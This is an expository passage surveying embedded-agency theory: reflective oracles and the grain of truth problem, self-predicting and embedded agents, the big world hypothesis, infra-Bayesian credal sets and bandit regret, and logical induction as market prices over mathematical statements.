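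### Players who can predict each other

Reflective oracles let a player predict an opponent without running the opponent's program. The player asks the oracle whether the opponent will show heads with a probability above 1/2, then asks about 3/4 if the answer is yes or 1/4 if it is no. Ten questions of this kind determine the probability to within about a thousandth. Neither player has to simulate the other, so they avoid an endless loop of simulations.

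A Bayesian can then average over all programs that use the oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that, once the oracle has completed this mixture into a full probability distribution, one of these programs can compute it. The completed mixture therefore belongs to the class of hypotheses it averages over.

The player must still choose an action. Suppose that the mixture implies an expected reward of V(a) from action a and V(b) from action b, both between 0 and 1. The player writes a small program that prints 1 with probability

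(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If a is worth 0.8 and b is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says yes and the player chooses a. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is fine. Programs that tried to approximate AIXI could keep switching forever in such a tie, but this method settles the tie with one question.

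The resulting class contains every computable strategy and also the best strategies of Bayesians who consider the whole class possible, which solves the grain of truth problem. Putnam's recipe doesn't defeat the mixture. A program can use the oracle to find which symbol has the lower probability under the mixture and then print that symbol, but this program is now one of the mixture's hypotheses. If its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the regret bound implies that it prints the less likely symbol fewer than 1,000 times on average. At all remaining steps, both symbols have probability one half under the mixture, and the oracle answers at random, so the program's output is random too.

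A grain of truth isn't enough for good play if the agents don't know the rules of the game. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that two Bayesian agents with dogmatic priors can each follow a fixed policy in matching pennies forever. For example, one might always show heads while the other repeats heads, heads, tails. Either could win every round by changing its policy, but each expects disaster if it does. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this problem. The probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1, even if at first they don't know the rules or that other players exist.

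### What the solution assumes about computing power

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that at least one is limit-computable. Their algorithm builds a table of rounded answers to the first few questions, then runs the programs in those questions for a limited number of steps and checks whether any contradicts the table. If none does, the algorithm adds another question, allows more steps and rounds more finely. Otherwise, it changes earlier answers. Each entry changes only finitely many times, but no general method can tell when an entry has reached its final value.

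Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to games with more than two actions and to players with different sets of actions. They also prove that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian players who use a reflective oracle in a known repeated game, which the 2016 paper suggested but did not prove. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next reward end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

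This result is surprising because a Bayesian has a reason to randomize only if both actions have exactly the same expected reward. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that adding a small random number to every payoff almost always eliminates such ties, and the players then fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their games have computable payoffs, which excludes arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle's freedom in completing the mixture can make the rewards exactly equal. The reply is correct, but the result then depends heavily on perfect precision.

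All the players must also use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. Like the obedient program in the table, their problem has several consistent answers. Everyone may keep left under one oracle and right under another, so drivers who consult different oracles may crash. Sharing an oracle therefore amounts to a kind of agreement before the game begins. Wyeth and colleagues say this assumption is hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

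The solution does not affect irreflexivity. According to the MIRI essay, agents with reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power, as AIXI does. A physical player would have to stop the table-building algorithm, and if a program decides when, Putnam's recipe can defeat the player. Two players who stop at different times may also have different tables, in which case they lack the agreement that the proofs require.

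### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI expects to choose the best available action at every later step, so it never has to learn how it behaves. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts its own future actions from its past ones, as it would predict another agent's, and picks the present action that looks best given those predictions. The argument that it comes to act like AIXI assumes that its own policy is among those it considers. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class where this holds. The argument also needs an assumption about how the agent would act in situations it never reaches, which has not been proven for any class.

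*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes each hypothesis a whole universe that includes the agent. The agent predicts its observations and its own actions together, so each can be evidence about the other. This matters when the universe contains similar agents, such as copies of the same AI system.

A Solomonoff prior over universes favors those whose agents resemble each other. If an agent's program is 10,000 bits long, describing two unrelated agents of that length takes about 20,000 bits. Describing two copies takes only 10,000 bits plus a short instruction to copy the program. If that instruction takes 100 bits, the universe with copies starts with 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as much weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

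Similarity can change what an agent should do, at least if the agent treats its own choice as evidence of what others will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the agent expects the other player to make the same choice with probability s, whatever that choice is. The expected reward is then 0.75 × s for cooperating and 1 − 0.75 × s for defecting, so cooperating is better if s is greater than 2/3. This is evidential decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice causes, and it will defect even against an exact copy because its choice has no effect on the other player's. Philosophers disagree about which theory is rational. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential approach for embedded agents.

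Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents eventually settle into a pattern in which each one responds almost optimally to its own beliefs about the universe, including itself. The proof requires a grain of truth, which they again obtain from reflective oracles, for a class that includes all computable universes. These agents can therefore include themselves in their hypotheses, but they still need an oracle that no physical part of a universe could fully compute.

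### A world that is always bigger

Another response is to accept that the world is too big and ask how a limited agent should learn in it. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should instead keep adapting to new experience. Researchers usually test this idea by restricting an agent's memory or computing time. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues wanted a setting in which any agent, however large, is limited because it is inside the world.

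Their worlds can run any program, and the same local rule applies everywhere, so what happens next at a place depends only on its immediate surroundings. Conway's Game of Life is an example. An agent is a finite group of cells whose pattern carries out a computation. Neighboring cells supply its observations, and some of the cells hold its actions.

Since the grid is infinite, the world is bigger than every agent in it. An agent of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so if its observations never change, it must start repeating itself within 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Predicting far ahead is also difficult, because the state of one cell 100 steps from now can depend on any of the 40,401 cells in the surrounding square, far more than the agent contains. Lewandowski and colleagues add that an agent can't be arbitrarily small and that each step of its computation may take many steps of the world. In general,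 an agent can't observe the world in full detail or keep up with it.

To measure how well an agent adapts, they define its interactivity as

K(future) − K(future | past),

where K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's next stretch of observations and actions, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given the earlier record. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because its future is simple. An agent that acts on coin flips also scores close to zero, because the past doesn't help to predict it. A high score requires behavior that is complex but predictable from experience.

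Lewandowski and colleagues' proof that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity seems to have a gap. It assumes that the agent produces the whole record, but the record also includes observations. If a tiny agent kept observing the same incompressible million-bit picture, its interactivity score could reach about a million bits, far above its capacity. The limit is more convincing for an agent that observes only its own actions.

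They also argue that an agent does worse if it stops learning. But for simple machines, they count any change of internal state as learning. By that standard, a machine that replays a fixed random sequence is learning whenever it moves to the next symbol, and it can have high interactivity without adapting to anything.

Lewandowski and colleagues did use an agent in their experiments that observes only its own actions. Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, and a simple linear predictor learned to forecast later actions. Since no program can compute K, they used prediction error instead. They compared a frozen copy of the predictor with one that kept learning over the next ten steps. A neural network chose the actions and earned a higher score when the frozen copy made larger errors than the learning one. To keep scoring well, it had to keep producing patterns that were new but learnable.

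The scores of ordinary deep networks collapsed on this task, and their actions had no predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear step between layers, kept their scores up by producing slowly changing waves. Making them wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot.

The networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that their training method can become unstable, which may explain part of the difference. The experiments show that a learner can face an endless supply of new problems when it has to predict only itself. They included no outside world, so they don't test how well a small agent copes with a large environment.

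## Can a hypothesis describe only part of the world?

A reasoner that can't model its whole universe may still find a rule that holds in one part of it. People, for example, learn how long a kettle takes to boil without having a theory of the stock market. But Solomonoff's reasoner has only complete hypotheses, which must also cover the parts of the world that follow no rule it could compute.

### A string that is half predictable

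*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) asks whether Solomonoff induction can still learn a simple rule that covers only part of the data. In its example, every even-numbered bit of a string copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. A child would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits of a string that begins 00 11 11 00 11.

Suppose each even bit of a string copies the odd bit before it. If coin flips supply the odd bits, the reasoner will learn to predict the even bits. A short program gives each odd bit a probability of one half and copies it to the next place, so the true law is in the hypothesis class and the usual theorem applies. The problem is harder when the odd bits follow no computable law, for example when they are the answers from a box that solves the halting problem, because no hypothesis in the class then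 gives the right probabilities for the whole string.

The regret bound doesn't settle this case, because it limits only the total loss. One computable rival guesses on the odd bits and copies on the even ones. If the reasoner predicts the halting answers better than this rival does, the bound still holds even if the reasoner's loss on the even bits is higher by the same amount.

Many practical tasks require predicting only part of the data. A program that reads handwriting receives a picture, then the correct letter, then another picture, and so on, but it only needs to predict the letters. Each letter depends on its picture in a fairly simple way, while the order in which pictures arrive may follow no simple law.

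### Programs that stop at the wrong moment

The answer depends on whether the Solomonoff prior is normalised, which rarely matters. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that the prior gives to a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than one. Solomonoff normalised them by dividing both by their sum at every step, but most later researchers left them as they were. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised probability of the correct even bit approaches 1 on every string that obeys the copying rule. Without normalisation, the probability doesn't approach 1 on some of these strings.

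To build such a string, they use a method related to Putnam's. A program approximates the Solomonoff prior from below, and whenever its estimate for one continuation of the string exceeds 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it appends the opposite bit. Each step removes more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ from the remaining probability, so the program must eventually stop adding bits, and both continuations then have a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The string is far more probable, because the program that built it contains little more than the number 100, which takes about 14 bits to encode. Ignoring constants, the reasoner gives the two possible next bits a combined probability of about 2⁻⁸⁵, so it is almost certain that no more bits will come. The program keeps running but never adds another bit, because neither estimate will ever exceed 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

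If we join such strings together, with larger and larger numbers in place of 100, and then write every bit twice, the result obeys the copying rule. On this string, the unnormalised predictor repeatedly assigns a high probability to the string ending. The failure is mild because the probability of the correct bit never falls below some fixed positive number, and the wrong bit's probability becomes negligible by comparison.

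The proof for the normalised predictor compares programs that stop with programs that carry on. If a program breaks the copying rule, the rule shows where the first violation is, so the program contains enough information to stop there. But a program that stops at a chosen place could print either final bit with almost no change in length, so the wrong bit gets at most about as much weight as the stopping programs give the right one. Programs that carry on don't have to specify where to stop. By an unpublished 2010 theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, the ratio of the total weight of all programs for the string to the weight of the stopping programs grows without limit, so the wrong bit's share shrinks to zero.

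The same argument works for any computable rule that sometimes makes no prediction, as long as the rule halts in those cases and every prediction it makes is right. It doesn't cover a rule that correctly identifies programs that halt but runs forever on the others.

Nobody has proved how quickly the normalised predictor learns, or that it learns patterns that hold only some of the time. For example, suppose each even bit copies the previous bit with probability 90% and the odd bits are arbitrary. The reasoner's probability that an even bit will be a copy would probably approach 90%, but this is unproven.

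### An agent that treats its own actions as data

AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as inputs and predict only the observations that follow. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and observations as one string, as if the same laws produced both. This suits an agent that is part of the world. But the process that chooses joint AIXI's actions is outside its hypothesis class, so Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as arbitrary, like the odd bits of the half-predictable string.

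In a very simple test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, unnormalised joint AIXI never becomes sure of this rule, and its total log loss on the rewards grows without limit. Ordinary AIXI's total loss stays below a fixed number because this environment is one of its hypotheses. With normalisation, joint AIXI learns to predict the observations from any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes.

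Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that joint AIXI would behave badly in practice, because it might never choose the troublesome sequences of actions. The positive result doesn't show that it would behave well either, since AIXI with a dogmatic prior also predicted its rewards correctly while it kept pulling the worse lever. Joint AIXI follows a form of evidential decision theory, because it treats each action as evidence about its environment by giving more weight to hypotheses that predicted the action.

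### Hypotheses that leave things out

Solomonoff's reasoner can learn the copying rule only because it considers every program. If a reasoner can hold only a few hundred complete hypotheses, its weights may shift back and forth among them no matter how reliable the copying rule is.

Infra-Bayesianism lets the rule itself be a hypothesis. Vanessa Kosoy developed the theory with Alex Appel, according to the podcast AXRP's 2021 interview with her. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as building on imprecise probability, an older field, to remedy the failure of realizability.

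Each hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" means that it contains the limit of any sequence of its members. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, trace the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi. For the half-predictable string, the credal set is

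C = all distributions P with P(bit 2n = bit 2n − 1) = 1 for every n.

One member of C makes the odd bits coin flips, another makes them all zeros, and another makes them the halting answers. C doesn't give them different weights. The hypothesis is only that the world is one of C's members or a mixture of them. If the even bits copied with probability 90% whatever the earlier bits had been, replacing the 1 with 0.9 would give the credal set for that case.

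A credal set doesn't give every event a single probability, so a reasoner can't use it to calculate an ordinary expected payoff. An infra-Bayesian instead judges each plan by its worst expected payoff:

V(plan) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the plan's expected payoff under P.

It then picks the plan with the highest V. Suppose it can bet on each bit, winning 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong, or pass and get nothing. On even bits, copying earns a point under every distribution in C. On odd bits, whichever side it bets on, some distribution in C makes it lose every time, so it passes. Over a million bits, it earns 500,000 points in any world that obeys the rule, without modeling the odd bits.

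An infra-Bayesian agent can start with a prior over many credal sets and learn which ones fit. If the class of sets is learnable, the agent's average payoff approaches at least the value that the true credal set guarantees. A credal set counts as true if it contains the actual distribution, however broad it is. This condition is much weaker than ordinary realizability, but a broader set also guarantees less. For example, the set of all distributions is true in every possible world, but it guarantees only the worst payoff the agent could be forced to accept.

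Several of these hypotheses can be true at once. For example, a world may satisfy both "every even bit copies the one before" and "every tenth bit is 0". Partial hypotheses also make irreflexivity less of an obstacle, since a reasoner can hold a rule that takes little computation about one part of the world even if it could never have enough computing power for the rest.

### Updating without abandoning a good plan

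The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each of its distributions separately. This can make a reasoner abandon a plan that it correctly judged to be best.

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the player wins a prize. Otherwise the player is told that the ball is not yellow and must bet on red or black for the same prize.

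Before the draw, the best plan is to bet on black. This plan wins on every black or yellow ball, so its chance of success is exactly 2/3. Planning to bet on red guarantees only a 1/3 chance of success, because there may be no yellow balls.

Now the player hears "not yellow" and updates each distribution separately. There may be no black balls, so the worst-case probability of black is 0, while that of red is 1/3. The player would therefore switch to red, giving up a guaranteed 2/3 for a guaranteed 1/3.

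Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by also recording, for each distribution, how probable it made the observation and what the player would have won otherwise. If the urn has no black balls, 60 of the 90 are yellow, and the player would have won on any of those. Counting that prize, betting on black is still worth 2/3 under every distribution, so the player keeps to the plan.

### A bet against someone who can predict the answers

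*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a betting game to argue that a Bayesian can lose money where an infra-Bayesian would not. The game has two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and the four combinations of answers are equally likely. An agent called Omega, which is very good at predicting both the true answers and the player's bets, chooses which question to ask. The player can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

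Bob is a Bayesian who believes that he has an even chance of being right. He expects to gain

0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05

per round, so he bets. But Omega always asks a question that Bob will get wrong, if there is one. Suppose that Bob would answer yes to both.

| True answers to A and B | Probability | What Omega asks | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1/4 | Either question | +1.1 |
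| Yes, no | 1/4 | B | −1 |
| No, yes | 1/4 | A | −1 |
| No, no | 1/4 | Either question | −1 |

His average payoff per round is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475. Over 1,000 rounds, he expects to gain 50 but loses about 475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that contains every distribution in which the four combinations are equally likely, without restricting how Omega chooses. Whatever pair of answers she gives, one distribution in the set has Omega choosing as in the table, so her worst expected payoff from betting is −0.475. Declining pays 0 under every distribution, so she declines. She would bet only if a win paid more than 3.

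Bob could try to avoid the loss by learning how Omega chooses. If he noticed that the correct answer is usually no, he might start betting on no, but Omega would foresee that too. Bob won't decline to bet under any single distribution as long as he assumes that his bet doesn't affect the answer. Once he has heard the question, he must assign a probability of at least one half to either yes or no, so betting on the likelier answer has an expected gain of at least 0.05.

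Bob could also flip a coin. If Omega can't predict the coin, Bob will be right half the time whatever Omega asks, and he really will gain 0.05 per round. An infra-Bayesian could do the same. The example works only if Omega can predict the coin too.

Bob's best reply is to drop the assumption that his bet doesn't affect the answer. He could adopt the hypothesis "whatever I bet, I lose three times out of four", which predicts his payoffs correctly and implies that he should decline. The post treats this as postulating an odd causal structure, and the hypothesis does misdescribe the world, because Bob's bets don't change any facts, but it is an ordinary hypothesis for predicting payoffs. AIXI's class contains it, since the environments in that class can compute a reward from an action in any computable way. If its program were 10 bits longer than the one for even chances, it would become the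 more probable of the two after about 53 rounds, by which time Bob would have lost about 25.

The bet is therefore a strong argument against a Bayesian who insists on the causal assumption, and a weaker one against Bayesians in general. Traditional arguments that a person's bets are irrational also assume that the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor, while Omega knows almost everything. Ingrid avoids the loss from the first round without having to believe a false account of causes. But if Omega turns out to choose its questions by flipping a coin, Bob would gain about 50 over 1,000 rounds, and Ingrid would gain nothing unless she also had a hypothesis that described the coin.

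### Proofs about slot machines

Theorists studying how well an infra-Bayesian can learn have started with a simple kind of problem called a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines and must play them to find out which is best. In the usual version, each machine has a fixed probability distribution over payoffs.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives each machine a fixed but unknown credal set instead. On every round, the learner picks a machine and an opponent picks any distribution from that machine's set. The regret after T rounds is

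T × V* − the learner's expected total reward,

where V* is the highest worst-case reward that any machine offers. For example, the left machine might pay a dollar with a probability that varies between 40% and 90%, while the right machine always pays with probability 50%. V* is then 50 cents. A learner who always plays the right machine has no regret, even if the left one would have paid 90% of the time throughout.

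Kosoy proved upper and lower bounds on this regret. For a large class of problems in which rewards depend linearly on the choices, the regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T. After a million rounds, the regret would be 1,000 times some constant, so the average shortfall per round is small and keeps shrinking.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the theory to general classes of credal sets, using a number that measures how hard a class is to learn. Roughly, this number is the reward a learner could be missing on hypotheses that its observations barely distinguish from a reference model. A hypothesis whose squared distance from the reference model is somewhat above the limit still counts in part, with half weight at twice the limit.

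None of this shows that a real computer could do the learning, but Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which it could. In their problem, each choice is a point in a ball, and so is each outcome. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the choice to the average outcome and leave everything else open. For instance, a farmer who chooses how much fertiliser to use on two fields might know that this amount determines their average total yield, while the opponent decides how to divide that yield between the fields.

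Their simplest learner keeps a record, almost empty at first, of the average outcomes it treats as possible for each choice. If the record has no outcome for some choice, the learner tries that choice. Otherwise, it makes the choice whose worst recorded outcome is best. It repeats the choice n times, averages the results to reduce noise, and enlarges the record if the average falls outside it. Because the record starts too small, the learner is optimistic about what the opponent can do, and it either gets the reward it expects or enlarges its record. It never has to learn about outcomes that the true law allows but the opponent never uses.

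Ignoring constants and logarithms, this learner's regret is about n + T/√n. For a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 give a regret of around 20,000. A better version reduces this to about √T, or 1,000, and runs in polynomial time. No learner can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. But several slight generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for solving them.

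When realizability fails, the usual approach is agnostic learning, where the goal is to do as well as the best strategy in a fixed list without assuming anything about the world. Kosoy and Pathak note that this is often intractable even in simple problems. In bandit problems, the regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies, and for infinite lists no guarantee is possible. Their own learner has an easier target, because it is compared with a strategy chosen using knowledge of the true credal set but not of what the opponent will do.

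In a bandit problem, a bad choice on one round doesn't affect later rounds. For worlds that change in response to actions, there are proofs that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn if the world has finitely many states and the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the opponent does. Without such a condition, the agent is no better off than AIXI, because a complete hypothesis is a credal set with one member, so the problem of the two buttons that can be pressed only once still applies.

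### What pessimism costs

One worry is that the worst case is always terrible, since a meteor might destroy the agent in the next second. If the meteor will destroy the agent whatever it does, every plan has the same payoff under that hypothesis, so the possibility doesn't affect the agent's choice. If some actions would help, the agent can hold another hypothesis that limits the probability of meteors, and can become more confident in it through experience. Defenders of the theory say that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

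Critics have found a subtler problem: the guarantee ensures very little when the world is better for the agent than its hypotheses require. Suppose the agent loses 3 points on each day of bad weather. Each day it also chooses whether to be careful or careless, and it loses 1 point if it is careless, so it should always be careful. Each of its hypotheses only restricts the probability of bad weather on any day to a certain range.

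One foolish policy is to be careless as long as the weather strictly alternates between good and bad, and careful forever after the first exception. Under most of the hypotheses, the pattern soon breaks and the policy loses little. The opponent can keep the pattern going only if the range runs from 0 to 1. But an opponent with that much power would rather send bad weather every day, because the agent then loses 3 points a day. If the weather alternated, the agent would lose an average of 1.5 points a day to the weather plus 1 to carelessness. The policy therefore has low regret under every hypothesis, even though it wastes a point per day forever if the weather really does alternate.

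Adding the hypothesis that the weather alternates would solve this. The agent could then count on losing only 1.5 per day, so a policy that lost 2.5 would have high regret. The new hypothesis doesn't have to describe the whole pattern, which is an advantage over ordinary Bayesian learning. Suppose the weather is good on days whose number is divisible by 4, 9 or any larger square, and bad on the other 61% of days. A policy that is careless whenever the weather follows this pattern loses about 2.82 per day. An agent that uses the partial rule "days divisible by 4 or 9 are good" can guarantee a loss of at most 2 per day, so a learner with that rule in its class can't follow the careless policy and still have low regret.

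It remains unclear which partial rules would explain enough of the good things that happen in the real world. One suggestion is to include hypotheses of the form "everything else lowers my score by at most c points per day on average". But the average needs a time span. If the span is 1,000 days, a longer run of bad days refutes the hypothesis, and a world in which the runs keep getting longer refutes every hypothesis of this form. If the span is the agent's whole life, testing some of the hypotheses would lose too many points. For example, to find out whether years of carelessness will eventually bring a huge reward, an agent would have to be careless for years.

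Defenders reply that the foolish policy is contrived. A natural learning method picks a hypothesis that fits the data and does what would be best if that hypothesis were true, so the method would be careless only if carelessness were best under some plausible hypothesis. They add that any agent has to try things that look unwise in order to learn. But they accept that low regret doesn't by itself rule out the foolish policy, and they have not found a stronger requirement that does. One candidate was to require that the agent eventually do what is best under the true hypothesis. This fails because two credal sets can both be true and have different best actions.

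Solomonoff's reasoner can learn the copying rule without partial hypotheses, so the case for credal sets is strongest for an agent that has to act and can hold only a small class of hypotheses. The known efficient methods for such agents cover only a narrow class of bandit problems.

### Physics without a separate observer

AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses an extension of the theory to agents that are part of the universe. This extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, avoids the long bridging rules that complete hypotheses need. Each hypothesis is a single credal set over both the state of the physical world and the outputs of all the programs in some large collection. A mathematical construction uses this set to determine which programs the universe is running. The agent finds its place in the universe by identifying where its own program runs and with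 what inputs. The construction needs credal sets because, with a single probability distribution, more or less every program would count as running.

The agent's goals also have to refer to which programs run. This leads to the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse. It follows that the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and that creating a world full of suffering is never bad in itself. Defenders admit that this conflicts with what people seem to want, and they have no solution they find fully satisfying.

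Some critics trace the problem to worst-case reasoning. An agent that assumes the worst about places it can't observe may suppose that those places already contain countless copies of every kind of misery. If it also believes that each extra copy of an experience matters less than the last, it will see almost no harm in adding one more. Defenders answer that this follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow any program to be running out of sight. Physicalism allows this to get certain mathematical properties, and its developers don't yet know whether those properties are necessary.

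## Can a reasoner know the laws without computing their consequences?

Credal sets help a reasoner that has no theory of some part of the world. The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's MIRI essay instead knows the true theory but can't work out most of its consequences.

The agent's remaining uncertainty is logical uncertainty, the kind that can be resolved by thinking for longer, without observing anything. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate it with a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, and then only an observation can help. But if the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, we could work out the answer ourselves.

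Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for a reasoner who knows the laws but not their consequences. Suppose a mathematical calculation would give the digit 7, but the reasoner hasn't done it. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, the digit is 7" is a necessary truth. A statement can't be less probable than one that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. This is logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes. Philosophers and statisticians have known about the problem since at least 1950, when I. J. Good discussed it.

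### Bayes' rule with a missing number

To update a theory's weight, a reasoner needs the probability that the theory gave to the data. Suppose a physicist gives theories A and B equal weight, and a detector clicks. A gave the click a probability of 0.7. B also gave it some definite probability b, but finding b would take a year of computing. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of A is

0.7 / (0.7 + b).

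Since b could be anything from 0 to 1, this weight could be anything from 0.41 to 1. After ten clicks, each with a probability of 0.7 under A, the weight could be anything from 0.03 to 1, so the physicist still can't tell which theory the data favor.

A natural remedy is for the reasoner to give every mathematical statement a probability, including statements about b, and to apply Bayes' rule whenever it proves something. Its hypotheses are then "worlds" that label every statement true or false, and some of these worlds contain contradictions that nobody has found yet.

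### Why proofs can make beliefs swing

Demski and Garrabrant explain in the MIRI essay that this remedy fails because no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, such as arithmetic. Suppose a program computed probabilities that were above 2/3 for every theorem. Any statement that the theory refutes would then have a probability below 1/3, because its negation is a theorem. The program could therefore separate the theorems from the refutable statements. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for arithmetic, even if any answer is allowed for statements that the theory leaves undecided.

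So however many theorems the reasoner has updated on, it still gives others a probability of at most 2/3. This means that the worlds in which every theorem is true have a total prior weight of zero, so realizability fails completely. If those worlds had positive weight, updating on enough theorems would raise it above 2/3, and every theorem would then have a probability above 2/3.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the reasoner gives even odds both to the conjecture and to an unrelated statement, which is a theorem the reasoner hasn't proved. Then "if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so is the second statement" is also a theorem. Suppose the reasoner gets a proof of this implication before a proof of the second statement itself. The four combinations of true and false each had probability 1/4, and the proof eliminates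 the one in which only Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture's probability therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

Each further proof of this kind halves the odds of Goldbach's conjecture, so after ten of them the odds are 1 to 1,024. Twenty proofs that begin "if Goldbach's conjecture is false" would then bring the odds to 1,024 to 1 in its favor. Everything the reasoner learned was true but unrelated to the conjecture. There are infinitely many suitable theorems, so someone who chose the order of the proofs could keep the odds swinging until somebody settled the conjecture. A different order might avoid the swings, but the usual proof that beliefs converge doesn't apply, because it requires the truth to have positive weight.

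### Beliefs as prices

The traditional defence of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, known as a Dutch book. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows just one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can construct one. Logical induction weakens the standard by considering only bookmakers who can find their bets quickly.

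Garrabrant and colleagues describe the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Every day the reasoner sets new prices, and a separate process adds theorems to a list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

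A trader is a rule that sets how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, given the prices so far. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n is polynomial in n. We value its shares in every world that the theorems listed so far haven't ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such worlds, are bounded below but not above. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe this as earning unbounded profits with "finite risk tolerance".

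Suppose the market always sells shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and a trader buys one every day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. Its shares are then worth $1 each, and it gains another 50 cents every day forever, so it exploits the market.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever settles. If the theory proves that at least one of two statements is true, but not which one, then one share of each is together worth at least $1. If the shares are priced at 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 50 cents.

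The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. Any sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

### Finding prices that nobody can exploit

Traders' orders must change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a market might have no stable price for a statement such as "this statement's price is below 50 cents today". The statement is true at 49 cents, so its shares are worth $1 and traders should buy, but it is false at 50 cents, so they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling would profit at every price. If its orders must change gradually, there is a price between 49 and 50 cents at which it neither buys nor sells.

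Garrabrant and colleagues use this to build a logical inductor. For any one trader, a program can find prices at which the trader makes no trades, or at least can't profit. (If the trader would buy even at $1, a price of $1 is safe, because no share is ever worth more.) The program then combines the orders of efficient traders into one "supertrader", adding more traders from a list of them all each day. They design the supertrader so that it would exploit the market if any of its members did. The program sets prices that the supertrader can't exploit, so no efficient trader can exploit the market either.

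### What the prices come to reflect

A logical inductor's prices settle down instead of swinging forever, because no efficient trader can exploit the market. If the price of Goldbach's conjecture kept falling below 40 cents and rising back above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limiting prices are consistent, so the price of every theorem approaches $1 and the price of every refutable statement approaches zero.

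Prices can also become accurate long before a proof is available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The only way to confirm it for input n is to run the program, which might take ten times as long for each successive input. On day 30, the program could still need another 10²⁹ days to finish on input 30. Yet the day-n price of a share in "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows. If it kept falling below 95 cents, a patient trader could buy a share, wait for the program to finish, make a profit of at least 5 cents and repeat.

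Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them. After checking enough of these results, Hardy could reasonably believe new ones that he could not yet prove.

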